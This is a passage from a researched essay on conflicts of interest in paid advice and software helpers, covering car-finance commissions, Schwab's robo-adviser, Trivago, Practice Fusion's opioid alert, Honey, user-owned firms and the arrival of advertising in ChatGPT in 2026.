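Opponents of fiduciary rules could cite the second number as proof that paperwork drives firms out. Bhattacharya and colleagues built a model to find out how much it did. Extra paperwork raises costs for all advisers, while the threat of a lawsuit raises the cost of giving bad advice. They found that both effects mattered. In their simulations, advice kept improving as the duty became stricter, though simulations of much stricter rules are a weaker guide than data on existing ones. An earlier version of the study found no fall in the volume of sales, so clients could apparently still buy annuities. But people who buy annuities have savings, so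 this result can't settle the British argument about poorer clients.

Even the prospect of a fiduciary duty can change what brokers sell. In 2016 the US Department of Labor moved to hold brokers to a fiduciary standard when they advised on retirement savings. Egan and colleagues found that sales of high-expense annuities then fell by 52%. Insurers also offered more low-expense products. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2018.

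### Commission on British car loans

Most British drivers who borrow to buy a car arrange the loan at the dealership. The dealer picks a lender, fills in the forms and collects a commission. Until the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) banned it in January 2021, many lenders used *discretionary commission*, which let the dealer set the interest rate within a range and earn more by setting a higher one. A buyer who negotiated £300 off the price could lose that saving to a higher rate on the loan. The FCA estimated in 2019 that a high commission could add about £1,100 in interest to a typical four-year loan of £10,000.

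The ban did not settle what lenders owed past customers. In October 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that dealers arranging loans owed customers duties of loyalty, and that lenders were liable for commissions the customers had not knowingly accepted. The Supreme Court overturned most of that decision on 1 August 2025, in a ruling that the law firm Macfarlanes calls a landmark in its guide *Motor finance redress*. The judges held that a car dealer was not a fiduciary, even though it also arranged the loan, because it was a seller with its own interest and had not promised to put the customer first.

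One customer, Marcus Johnson, still won his case. He had bought a used Suzuki, and the lender had paid the dealer a commission of £1,650.95, about a quarter of the amount borrowed and 55% of the total cost of the credit. Documents gave Johnson the impression that the dealer would choose among several lenders, but the dealer had promised one of them the first chance to make the loan. The court found his relationship with the lender unfair under consumer credit law and ordered the lender to pay him the commission with interest.

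The FCA used that reasoning to design a compensation scheme for loans made between April 2007 and November 2024. FCA's *Millions of car finance customers to get payouts this year* (2026) sets out who qualifies. Broadly, the borrower must not have been clearly told about one of these arrangements:

- The dealer could raise the interest rate to earn more commission.
- The commission was at least 39% of the total cost of the credit and 10% of the loan.
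- The dealer used only one lender, or gave one lender first refusal, without an obvious link such as a shared brand name.

The scheme excludes most loans with a commission of up to £120 or £150, depending on the date, because the FCA thinks such sums are unlikely to have influenced anyone. For most other borrowers, compensation is the average of the commission and an estimate of their loss. The estimate assumes that a fair interest rate would have been 17% lower than the one they paid, or 21% lower on loans before April 2014. On a four-year loan of £10,000 at 10%, for example, a fair rate would be 8.3%, and the borrower would have overpaid by roughly £360. If the commission was £900, the compensation would be about £630 before interest and any cap.

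About 12.1 million loans qualify, with an average payment of around £830. If three-quarters of the borrowers claim, lenders will pay £7.5 billion, plus £1.6 billion in running costs, according to Business Quarter's *FCA identifies motor finance calculation errors* (2026).

As of early December 2026, lenders did not yet have to pay under the scheme. Three lenders and the group Consumer Voice have challenged it, and a tribunal suspended parts of it in July. In November the FCA admitted that it had miscategorised some loans when calculating the 17% figure. The error should change the average payment by less than £10, but the FCA asked Barclays to stop making settlement offers while it checks (Wraight, 2026, *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors and asks Barclays to pause settlement*). The tribunal will hear the case from 16 February to 3 March 2027. If the tribunal upholds the scheme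 and nobody appeals, the FCA expects payments to begin later that year (Wraight, 2026, *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended*). If the tribunal overturns it, customers will have to pursue individual complaints.

The earliest borrowers will have waited 20 years for compensation. The lenders must pay it, but the salespeople who chose the interest rates were rewarded at the time and may have left the trade long ago. Even a £9.1 billion bill does little to deter steering if it comes after the people responsible have left.

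### Schwab's automated adviser

Replacing the salesperson with software removes the commission but may not remove the conflict of interest. In 2015 the American broker Charles Schwab launched Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, an automated investment service, or *robo-adviser*. Clients answered questions about their goals and risk tolerance, and the software put their money into a mix of funds and adjusted the mix over time. Schwab advertised that it charged no advisory fee.

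Schwab earned its money from the cash in clients' portfolios. The software kept between 6% and 29.4% of each portfolio in cash, and Schwab moved this money to its own bank. The bank lent it out at a higher interest rate than it paid the clients and kept the difference. If a client had $50,000 in the service, with 15% of it in cash, and the bank earned 1.5 percentage points more than it paid, Schwab would make about $112 a year. A rival that charged a 0.25% fee would make $125 from the same client, but the client would see the charge.

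In June 2022, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment firms, found that Schwab had misled clients about why their portfolios held so much cash. For more than three years, Schwab had told them that a disciplined method for building portfolios determined the amount. According to the SEC, the amount depended on how much money Schwab wanted to make. Schwab's own data showed that in most market conditions the cash would leave clients with lower returns for the same risk. Some cash is reasonable in a portfolio, particularly for someone who may need the money soon.

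Three Schwab companies paid $187 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. The total included a $135 million penalty, and the SEC said the money would go to the affected clients. The firms running the portfolios were registered investment advisers, so they had owed those clients a fiduciary duty throughout.

A human adviser who thought 20% was too much cash could have told a client to invest more of it. With the robo-adviser, Schwab's managers set the percentages once and the software applied them to every account. This also made the SEC's case easier to prove, because it could examine one decision and the company's own analysis of it instead of reconstructing thousands of private conversations between advisers and clients.

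## Software helpers secretly paid by sellers

Schwab's software favoured the company that ran it, but a software helper can also favour outside sellers that pay it, much as commission-paid advisers do. Trivago helped people find hotels, Practice Fusion helped doctors keep medical records, and Honey helped shoppers find coupons. All three were free and made money from sellers in ways that few users understood.

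### Trivago's "best price"

Trivago compares what booking sites such as Expedia and Booking.com charge for the same hotel room. The traveller clicks on an offer and books on the site that made it. For years, Trivago's Australian home page carried the slogan "Find your ideal hotel for the best price".

For each hotel, Trivago showed one offer in large green type beside a "View Deal" button. Three more appeared in smaller type, and the traveller had to click "More Deals" to see the rest. Booking sites bid for this traffic by telling Trivago how much they would pay each time someone clicked on their offer, whether or not that person then booked. These fees were Trivago's main income. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020) explains how the software chose the green offer:

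1. It removed offers whose bids were below a minimum, so travellers might never see the cheapest price.
2. It adjusted the remaining bids, mostly using a score that Trivago said measured the quality of the booking site's page. Trivago did not prove this in court.
3. It combined each adjusted bid with the room price and some other data into a single score, and highlighted the offer with the highest score.

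The two sides' computer experts examined the code and the results for four cities on three days. They agreed that the green offer was more expensive than the cheapest one in 66.8% of listings. In 95.9% of those cases, the site behind the green offer had bid more than the site with the lowest price. But most of the price differences were small:

| Green offer compared with the cheapest | Share of listings |
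|---|---|
| Same price | 33.2% |
| Up to 1% more | 29.9% |
| 1–5% more | 16.2% |
| 5–10% more | 9.4% |
| 10–20% more | 8.6% |
| Over 20% more | 2.7% |

On a A$200 room, the difference was A$2 or less in nearly two-thirds of listings, but more than A$20 in about one in nine.

The experts disagreed about how much the bids mattered. Mr Bajanov, for the Australian regulator, trained a model to predict which offers had won, in which the bid had 53–59% of the weight and the room price only about 1%. Professor Parkes, for Trivago, changed the inputs and recalculated the results, which gave price 46–60% and the bid 34–45%. Parkes compared the offers to apartments in a neighbourhood where rents are similar. Natural light seems to decide which one people choose, but only because nobody would consider an overpriced one. Both experts could be right, since an offer needed a competitive price to have a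 chance, and a high bid often decided the winner. The judge did not have to choose between them, because the bid was very significant even on Parkes's figures.

Parkes also gave the best argument for using bids. A booking site can afford to bid more if more of its visitors go on to book, perhaps because its offer includes breakfast or free cancellation. In the searches Parkes checked, the more expensive green offers tended to have better extras. But Trivago's software did not consider those extras directly, and a site can also afford a higher bid if it makes more profit on each room. Someone looking for the "best price" would reasonably expect the cheapest offer, or at least a reason to pay more.

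In April 2022 the court ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million. According to the ACCC, which brought the case, Trivago admitted earning about A$58 million from clicks on offers that were not the cheapest, and these offers cost travellers about A$38 million extra. The court itself estimated the travellers' loss at about A$30 million, according to RNZ's *Australian court fines Trivago $45m for misleading customers on hotel pricing claims* (2022). The New Daily (2022) reported that the judge found Trivago had acted intentionally.

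Not all of the A$58 million was extra income, because Trivago would also have earned fees from clicks on the cheapest offers. If those clicks had paid half as much, the extra was A$29 million. Travellers lost A$38 million, so steering was profitable if each dollar of harm cost Trivago less than 76 cents. The penalty was about A$1.18 per dollar of harm, which would deter a company that was certain to be caught, but not one that thought it had an even chance of escaping.

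### Practice Fusion's pain alert

Practice Fusion supplied free medical-records software to tens of thousands of American doctors and other health workers. It made money partly from drug advertising, according to the law firm Dorsey (2020), and it also sold sponsored alerts. These appeared during an appointment and suggested a test or treatment based on the patient's record. Brouwer (2020) reports that the drug company Merck paid for one that told doctors when a patient was due for vaccines. Such an alert can benefit both the patient and the sponsor.

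The alert that led to criminal charges concerned extended-release opioids, highly addictive painkillers that work over many hours. Prosecutors called the sponsor "Pharma Co. X", and Brouwer identifies it as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. Purdue's leading product was labeled only for patients with severe, round-the-clock pain for whom other treatments were inadequate.

The charging document, *Information* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont, 2020), describes the deal using internal emails. In 2013 Practice Fusion and Purdue discussed using the records software to screen patients for their risk of opioid abuse, but they did not pursue this. By March 2015 a Practice Fusion salesperson saw an opportunity because doctors had become wary of high doses. Practice Fusion's staff estimated that an alert about pain would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and $8.5–11.3 million in extra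 opioid sales. One manager told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it to Purdue in person.

Purdue paid $959,700, taken equally from the marketing budgets of its three opioid brands. The contract stated that the alert would not encourage doctors to prescribe Purdue's products, but a summary shared within both companies gave the main goal as increasing prescriptions for them. A Purdue marketing director with no medical training helped choose the pain questionnaire and suggested a box that doctors could tick when they started a patient on an extended-release opioid. In March 2016, while the companies were designing the alert, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told doctors in new guidelines to prefer other treatments for chronic pain and, if they did use opioids, to start with the immediate-release kind. A doctor at each company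 read the guidelines and approved the alert without this advice.

The alert went live in July 2016 and worked in three stages:

1. The software prompted the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. If the patient had scored four or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, it suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain.
3. If the scores were repeatedly high, or a patient with chronic pain had completed the questionnaire, it asked for a treatment plan and offered a menu of ten options.

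The menu listed treatments alphabetically, so a check for a biased ranking would have found nothing wrong. Opioids, including extended-release ones, came seventh, after physical therapy and before "Pain resolved". The bias was in listing extended-release opioids at all for patients with moderate pain or those who had never taken an opioid, and in repeatedly drawing doctors' attention to pain.

The software displayed the alert more than 230 million times. Doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. Prosecutors used this difference to estimate that the alert caused tens of thousands of extra prescriptions, but they did not explain how they had allowed for other differences between the two groups, such as how many patients in pain each doctor saw. The companies reported that the share of treatment plans that included opioids fell from 33.1%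 to 20.2%. That figure came from what doctors wrote in the plans rather than from their prescriptions.

If there were 50,000 extra prescriptions, the alert produced one for every 4,600 times it appeared. A doctor could have seen it every day for months without changing a prescription, and would have been right to say it made no difference to their patients. Across 230 million alerts, an effect this small could still earn Purdue millions of dollars and put thousands of people at risk of addiction.

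In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. Practice Fusion admitted asking for and taking kickbacks from the opioid company, and paid about $26 million in criminal fines and forfeited money. The remaining $118.6 million settled civil claims, including some about thirteen other sponsored alerts and misrepresenting the software to obtain official certification. Practice Fusion did not admit those wider claims, and no court ruled on them.

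The settlement also required an independent organisation to review and approve every sponsored alert before Practice Fusion could use it. This protects patients better than a label naming the sponsor, which would leave busy doctors to spot the bias themselves. Prosecutors later accused Practice Fusion of breaking the agreement, and the two sides settled that dispute too (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont, *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*).

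### Honey's coupons and commissions

Honey is a browser extension that offers to look for coupon codes when someone is about to pay in an online shop. PayPal bought it for about $4 billion in 2020. Shoppers say it did not find the best discounts as promised, and online reviewers and video makers say it took commissions they had earned.

Those commissions come from *affiliate links*. When a shopper clicks the shop link in a reviewer's laptop recommendation, the shopper's browser stores the reviewer's ID. If the shopper then buys the laptop, the shop pays the reviewer a commission, which is up to 40% of the price for some products. Most shops give the whole commission to whoever supplied the last link the shopper clicked, even if another reviewer did more to persuade them.

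In their *Second Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2026), eleven creators and their companies allege that Honey exploited this rule. They say that when a shopper clicked Honey's pop-up, even just to close it, Honey briefly opened a hidden tab. The shop's system then recorded Honey as the source of the sale, and Honey's ID replaced the reviewer's. The creators say this happened even when Honey had found no discount.

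Their expert tested the claim by making two purchases from Dell through the same reviewer's link. The reviewer received a commission on the purchase made without Honey but not on the one made with it. If the account is accurate, this is good evidence that Honey could displace a reviewer, but two purchases are little evidence of how often it did so.

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint* (2026), PayPal argues that users gave Honey broad permissions when they installed it, and that any lost commissions result from the last-link rule, which PayPal doesn't control. PayPal also argues that many people would not have bought anything without Honey's coupons and rewards. This last argument is fair for shoppers who received a discount, but much weaker for those who closed the pop-up and bought anyway.

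In November 2025 the court dismissed an earlier version of the creators' lawsuit because they had not shown that their contracts entitled them to the commissions. The creators then added the contract terms and the test purchases, and on 22 June 2026 the judge let the case continue. At this stage a judge has to assume that the alleged facts are true, so the decision does not establish that Honey took anyone's money. The case was still pending at the end of July, with no settlement, according to Levine's *PayPal Honey Affiliate Lawsuit* (2025, since updated).

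The claim about coupons is also unproven. Shops pay Honey's commissions, and they generally prefer to give customers 5% off rather than 20%. If Honey kept a $3 commission on a $100 order by hiding the better code, the shopper would lose $15. Hiding it would be profitable as long as Honey lost less than 20 cents for each dollar the shopper lost. This shows only that Honey could have had a motive. British users sued over the promised discounts, but a judge dismissed their case in June 2026 because they could not connect the remedy they wanted to the loss they claimed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Honey Browser Extension Defeats Consumer Discount Deception Suit* (2026). PayPal did not have to prove that Honey found the best codes. MediaPost's *PayPal's Honey Users Want Appeals Court To Revive Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the users have appealed.

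Redirecting a commission doesn't change what the shopper pays. The reviewer loses the money, so shoppers have little reason to complain or even notice, though some may have used the link specifically to support the reviewer.

### How the payments came to light

A Trivago user could discover a bad recommendation by clicking "More Deals" and finding a lower price. Between December 2016 and early January 2018, Australians clicked a green offer in about 20 million visits but saw the "More Deals" list in only 4.7 million. Those who found a cheaper room still could not see the bids or know how often this happened to other travellers.

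The ACCC sued Trivago in August 2018 and could establish the pattern because the experts had the company's code and data. Its case covered December 2016 to September 2019, but InDaily Queensland's *Trivago cops $44 million fine over misleading hotel prices* (2022) dates the misleading claims back to late 2013. Trivago added a note headed "How payments to us affect ranking" in April 2019, eight months after the lawsuit began.

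Practice Fusion's alert also ran for nearly three years, until spring 2019. Doctors could have noticed that its menu did not follow the CDC's guidelines, but they could not see the emails or the contract behind it. The companies had planned the alert as an unbranded message, and patients normally had no reason to see the doctor's screen. A Practice Fusion employee had warned in 2014 that letting a sponsor influence clinical decisions had "legal implications". In December 2016 a Purdue lawyer considered pausing the alert, but it stayed in use for more than two years after that.

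Federal prosecutors in Vermont brought the arrangement to light. They did not say in the charges or the settlement announcement what first made them suspicious, and they mentioned no whistleblower. Dorsey notes that the same office had already pursued another records company, Greenway, over false claims about its software. Prosecutors may therefore have found the payments while investigating the wider industry.

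The technology journalist MegaLag made the accusations against Honey public on 22 December 2024, in a video investigation based on hundreds of documents and messages between Honey and shops. PPC Land reports that Honey had sponsored about 5,000 videos on 1,000 YouTube channels, so many creators had been advertising an extension that may have been taking commissions from creators like them. Over the following year, Honey's users on Google's Chrome browser fell from 20 million to 12 million, according to figures in the creators' complaint. Honey's users could remove the extension in a few clicks, whereas a medical practice that changes its records software has to move all its patients' files.

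Google revised its rules for Chrome extensions in March 2025. An extension may now add an affiliate link or code only if it gives the user a direct benefit, such as a discount, and the user has taken some related action. Google can remove an extension from its store for breaking the rule, which is much quicker than waiting for a court to decide who earned each commission.

It is unclear when Honey's alleged redirection began. The creators cite versions of its code from 2022 and 2023, and say the hidden tabs continued until at least December 2024. Ordinary shoppers were unlikely to notice a tab that closed within seconds. Professional testers might have, but the creators allege Honey was designed to behave differently for them.

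Most large affiliate networks, which manage the links and payments for shops, require extensions to *stand down* when a shopper has arrived through someone else's link, which means leaving the existing ID in place. The *Second Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint* alleges that Honey did so mainly for users who looked like testers. Honey allegedly checked whether the account was less than 30 days old, whether it had fewer than 65,000 reward points, and whether the browser held files left by the affiliate industry's own tools. The researcher Ben Edelman called this "Honey's Dieselgate", after the Volkswagen cars whose software reduced emissions during official tests. If the allegation is true, a tester who opened a new account would have seen Honey follow the rules, and would have needed an older account with many purchases to see what regular customers saw.

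## Products funded or owned by their users

Trivago, Practice Fusion and Honey charged their users nothing and took money from sellers. An obvious remedy is for users to pay for the product or own the company that makes it. Consumer Reports and Vanguard have worked this way for decades.

Products funded or owned by their users also help correct a bias in the evidence. Regulators and journalists investigated Sabre and HP's printers because something went wrong, so those cases can't show how often a conflict of interest leads to harm. A list of trusted products has the opposite bias, because people remember the ones that lasted. A fairer comparison would choose a group of similar products before anyone knew how they would turn out, then follow them all. Ad blockers are the closest example, because two of them began with the same code and then took different approaches to money.

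### Consumer Reports

Consumer Reports is an American non-profit that tests products and publishes ratings. New York State chartered it in February 1936 to advise consumers and run testing laboratories, according to its *Policies And Financials*. It accepts no advertising or free samples. Its shoppers buy every product it rates from ordinary shops, so manufacturers can't send it specially prepared ones. Testing costs $33 million a year, according to Consumer Reports' *Fighting for Safety, Health, and Fairness*.

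Consumer Reports gets most of its money from readers. Its *Financials* gives operating revenue of $244.4 million for the year to May 2025, including $208.3 million from subscriptions, newsstand copies and "other sales". In What's New in Publishing's *Consumer Reports’ Membership Model Shields Revenue as Traffic Declines*, its marketing chief, Khalid El Khatib, says about 70% of revenue comes from members and the rest from donations, brand licensing and a small amount of affiliate income. Together, these figures suggest that newsstand copies, licences and commissions bring in as much as $37 million a year, so Consumer Reports is not quite "funded entirely by members and donors", as it still describes itself.

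Consumer Reports puts affiliate links to shops beside its ratings, and may earn a commission when a reader clicks through to Amazon or Walmart and buys something. It also collects a fee when a member buys a car through TrueCar, a network of dealers. According to Consumer Reports' *Commercial Service Partners*, retailers cannot pay for a product's placement, review or rating. That rule blocks the kind of bidding that decided which offers Trivago showed in green, but Consumer Reports still has some incentive to encourage purchases, especially expensive ones. A $1,200 fridge usually earns it a larger commission than a $600 one, and a reader who keeps the old fridge earns it no commission.

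Licensing creates a more direct conflict of interest. For decades, Consumer Reports barred makers from mentioning its ratings in adverts. Around 2016 it began licensing whole articles to makers for their websites, and in 2021, after a pilot, it officially began selling them the right to advertise a "CR Recommended" mark, according to Retail Brew's *Why Consumer Reports lifted its decades-long ban on mentioning ratings in ads* (2024). Makers can't select only the flattering parts, and each advert must include a code that links to the product's strengths and weaknesses. LG, which has bought licences for several years, had a web page showing 29 recommended appliances.

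Only recommended products can earn this fee, so Consumer Reports has a reason to recommend more products. Members probably matter far more to its income, though. In the pilot, YGS, which sells the licences, charged $7,500 per model to use the mark for six months on a maker's own website and social media. At that price, LG's 29 appliances would bring in $435,000 a year. A member is worth about $37 a year, so Consumer Reports would lose as much if one member in 400 left because they distrusted a rating. But members would first have to suspect that the rating was wrong, and few people can check a washing machine's rating by testing the machine at home.

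Other consumer groups have made similar compromises. Australia's CHOICE licenses its "Recommended" logo to brands that do well in its tests. In Britain, Which?'s *Our statement of editorial independence* explains that a separate team sells the logos after the researchers have reached their verdict, and that Which? also earns affiliate income. Thorough testing seems hard to fund with members' fees alone.

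Refusing adverts also makes it expensive to find readers. Consumer Reports spent $56 million on promotion and marketing in the year to May 2025, well over its testing budget, and still lost about 5% of its members. It has about 4.6 million left, most of them over 55, while younger people can get free advice from YouTube or a chatbot. But membership fees also protect it from falling web traffic. Visits to its website have dropped by nearly 30% at times, as search engines and AI tools answer questions directly, but members pay whether or not they visit.

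### Vanguard

Vanguard is the world's second-largest investment manager. Its customers own its funds, and the funds own the company. Most fund companies have outside shareholders, who profit from the fees that investors pay. Vanguard has none, so it can use the savings from its growth to lower investors' fees.

After a round of cuts in early 2025, Vanguard's funds charged an average of 0.07% a year, compared with 0.44% across the industry, according to Yahoo Finance's *Vanguard Slashed Its Fees. That's Good News*. Vanguard's *Value of ownership* gives 0.06% after further cuts in 2026. At that rate, an investor with $100,000 would pay $60 a year, instead of $440 at the 0.44% average. The comparison favors Vanguard because it has an unusually large share of its money in index funds, which are cheap for any company to run.

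It is hard to say how much of the difference comes from ownership. Kiplinger's *Vanguard Cuts Fund Fees Again. Here's Why That's Important for You* describes a "Vanguard Effect", in which Vanguard's low fees force other companies to cut theirs. The White Coat Investor, a personal finance site, argues that Vanguard is no longer the low-cost leader, since Fidelity, which is privately owned, and Charles Schwab, which has outside shareholders, now compete with it on price. Companies that want profits will evidently charge very little for an index fund when competition forces them to. Ownership probably mattered most in the earlier decades, when Vanguard had a reason to cut its fees before any rival forced it to. An analyst in ThinkAdvisor's *Vanguard Cuts Fees on 53 Funds* (2026) thought "the race to zero has largely been run", so there may not be much left to cut.

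Customer ownership didn't prevent Vanguard from creating conflicts of interest. A customer with one account has little say over how managers pay the sales staff, even as a part owner. In August 2025, Vanguard's advice business agreed to pay $19.5 million to settle an SEC case. The SEC found that Vanguard had not properly told clients that its advisers could earn more by enrolling them in a paid advice service.

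Customers who own a company can also have conflicting interests. In late 2020 Vanguard, whose fund investors own it, opened a cheaper version of its retirement funds to smaller pension plans. Many plans switched, so the original funds had to sell investments to pay them out, and some ordinary investors who stayed received large, unexpected tax bills. In January 2025 Vanguard agreed to pay about $106 million to settle the SEC's charges that it had misled these investors about the tax consequences.

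Vanguard has grown large under user ownership. Morningstar's *The Vanguard experiment enters a new era* reports that it managed about $10 trillion at the end of 2024, including 28% of the money Americans had in mutual funds and exchange-traded funds. Critics now worry about its size and reach. Vanguard's structure made its product cheaper than most rivals', whereas Consumer Reports has to charge for advice that ad-funded sites give away.

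### Adblock Plus and uBlock Origin

Adblock Plus is a browser extension that stops adverts from loading. In 2011 Eyeo, the German company behind it, began letting through "acceptable" adverts, such as those without pop-ups or autoplaying videos. Users had to change a setting to block these too.

According to Adblock Plus, advertisers in the scheme paid only if they gained more than 10 million extra ad views a month, and 90% of participants paid nothing. The Next Web (2015) reported that the rest gave Eyeo 30% of the extra revenue. By February 2015, Google, Amazon and Microsoft had all made deals, and Adblock Plus had more than 50 million monthly users, according to Sophos (2015).

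Eyeo had a reasonable case for allowing some adverts, since many people dislike intrusive adverts more than advertising in general, and small websites need the income. Large advertisers had to meet the same standards as everyone else, but Adblock Plus still blocked their adverts if they refused to pay, even though the fee made no difference to the person looking at the page. The fees also gave Eyeo a reason to leave acceptable adverts on by default, because it earned less when users turned them off.

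The publisher Axel Springer fought the scheme in court. Fortune (2016) reported that a German court had barred Adblock Plus from charging the publisher, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned the ruling in 2018. In the meantime, Eyeo opened a marketplace for medium-sized websites. According to Fortune (2016), Eyeo and a partner together took 6% of the advertising revenue, and the deals with Google and Amazon did not change.

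The programmer Raymond Hill released a rival blocker, uBlock, in 2014. The following year he handed the project to another developer, Chris Aljoudi, who asked for donations. Hill continued a separate version, uBlock Origin, and refused donations for it. In February 2015 the makers of a third extension, AdBlock, still claimed to take no money from advertisers, but that October AdBlock joined Eyeo's acceptable adverts scheme after its founder sold it. The company behind AdBlock bought uBlock in 2018, and by early 2019 uBlock was also letting acceptable adverts through, but uBlock Origin has never joined the scheme.

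This is better evidence than most, since uBlock and uBlock Origin started as the same product with much the same users but differed in whether anyone could buy them. But it is only one pair, and Hill's personality may explain the difference as much as his refusal of money does. uBlock Origin has no charter requiring it to serve its users, but its code is open, so other programmers could continue it if Hill sold out, as Hill himself continued uBlock's code after giving that project away.

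Hill refused money for uBlock Origin, but it still grew, and by 2024 it had more than 30 million users on Google's Chrome browser alone. The extension still depended on a browser maker that sells adverts. Google changed the rules for Chrome extensions, citing security and privacy, and in 2024 and 2025 Chrome stopped running uBlock Origin. Hill offers a less powerful version that follows the new rules. Adblock Plus, which may have lost some users' trust by taking advertisers' money, also adapted to the rules and kept its place in Chrome.

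### Mozilla and Google's money

The full version of uBlock Origin still works in Firefox, the browser made by Mozilla. Mozilla belongs to a non-profit foundation but gets most of its income from Google. In return, Firefox sends searches to Google unless the user chooses another search engine. Fortune (2024) reports that Google's payments made up $510 million of Mozilla's $593 million revenue (86%) in its 2021–2022 accounts.

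Many Firefox users would choose Google even if it weren't the default. Mozilla learned this after it made Yahoo the American default in 2014 and some users switched back to Google. But the trial judge in the US government's case against Google still found "a noticeable default effect", according to the government's brief (US Department of Justice, 2026). The judge also found that many people don't know that a default exists or that they can change it, which means they use Google because it paid to be the default.

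The payment doesn't seem to have influenced the rest of the browser. Firefox blocks many tracking cookies by default and supports the strongest ad blockers, and neither helps a company that sells advertising. Mozilla's non-profit mission may be part of the reason. But its ownership only determines who benefits from any profit, and doesn't limit how much of its revenue can come from one company.

Mozilla's dependence became a legal problem in August 2024, when Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly through deals like this one. The government wanted to ban the payments. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta agreed that the payments discourage browsers from switching but allowed them to continue. Google may no longer demand exclusivity or make its payments depend on keeping its search engine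 in place for more than a year. A Mozilla executive had testified that losing the money could start a "downward spiral" and put Firefox out of business, because no other search company could pay as much. Mehta also noted that if browsers kept Google as the default without payment, Google would save billions. He is prepared to reconsider a ban if competition doesn't recover.

Both sides appealed. In August 2026, Mozilla told the appeals court that a ban on Google paying to be the default search engine might force it to leave the browser market, according to TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google ‘threaten Firefox’* (2026). The states suing Google want the ban, arguing in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* that without it Google can use the profits from its past conduct to buy future defaults. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want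 DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the Justice Department and Google asked the court to hear the case as early as 9 December 2026.

Mozilla says it supports neither side in the wider case, and Mehta found its fears credible. Still, Mozilla exists to keep the web open, and it is now defending a monopolist's right to pay it. It has about $1.4 billion in reserves, more than twice its 2022 revenue, so it has some time to find other income.

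### Are paying customers safe?

Paying for a product doesn't always protect customers, although people often take the saying "if you aren't paying for the product, you are the product" to mean that it does. HP's customers paid for both the printer and the ink, and Amazon charged people for Prime memberships they hadn't meant to buy.

A company that sells subscriptions loses revenue when users cancel, which raises λ, its cost of harming them, but the commission on the other side of the steering condition stays the same. Suppose an assistant's maker earns $100 a year in profit from a subscriber and could earn another $30 by steering their purchases. Steering is profitable unless it makes the subscriber at least 30 percentage points more likely to cancel, which is unlikely if few people notice. Sellers may even pay more to reach subscribers, who have shown they have money to spend.

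Consumer Reports protects its readers by charging them a fee and by refusing adverts and free samples. An AI company can make a similar rule, as Anthropic did when it pledged to keep adverts out of its assistant Claude. But a company can usually drop a pledge more easily than a non-profit can change its charter.

A company that refuses sellers' money may also fail. Neeva, a search engine co-founded by Google's former head of advertising, Sridhar Ramaswamy, sold subscriptions instead of adverts and closed to the public in 2023. Its founders said it had been easier to persuade people to pay than to get them to try a new search engine. Ramaswamy testified at Google's trial that Google's payments for default positions "freeze the ecosystem in place". Judging user-funded products only by survivors such as Consumer Reports and Vanguard leaves out failures like Neeva, whose subscribers had to go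 back to search engines that sell adverts.

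## Advertising in AI assistants in 2026

Unlike Neeva, OpenAI had plenty of users, but it needed money to serve them. More than a billion people a week were using ChatGPT by August 2026, some of them for free. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) recalls that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called the combination of adverts and AI "unsettling". The company nevertheless began selling adverts in 2026.

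### How adverts came to ChatGPT

OpenAI announced its advertising plans on 16 January, several weeks before the first advert appeared, and published five principles with them. The most important is *answer independence*: "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" (OpenAI, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI also promised to keep conversations private from advertisers, to let users turn off personalised adverts, and always to offer a way to avoid adverts altogether. It said it did not optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT.

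OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the test covered logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, a subscription costing $8 a month. More expensive plans had no adverts.

OpenAI started with large buyers, asking some brands to commit at least $200,000 and charging $60 per thousand views, according to Quartz. Within six weeks, more than 600 advertisers were spending at a rate of over $100 million a year, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot*. Some wanted to buy more advertising space than OpenAI had. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Have Begun Showing Up For Logged-Out Users* reports that the company then added space by showing adverts to people who hadn't logged in.

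In March OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the adverts. It did not explain how it measured trust, and the low number of dismissals could also mean that people ignored the adverts.

Ads Manager, a self-service tool that let small firms buy adverts without an agency, opened to American businesses in May. In August OpenAI launched adverts in Britain, Japan, Brazil, Mexico and South Korea, then announced an expansion to 31 more countries in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). On 16 September it began testing Sponsored Agents, chatbots that a business pays for and that open when someone clicks its advert (OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*).

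By 21 October, ChatGPT adverts were available in 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries, but its September figure of 63 plus the 26 new countries makes 89. The advertiser figure includes anyone who has ever run a campaign, so the number active in a given week must be lower.

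### OpenAI's need for revenue

OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025, and its internal documents forecast a $14 billion loss for 2026, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future of ChatGPT*. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. In December, Fortune cited a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, but OpenAI said it was "rapidly growing".

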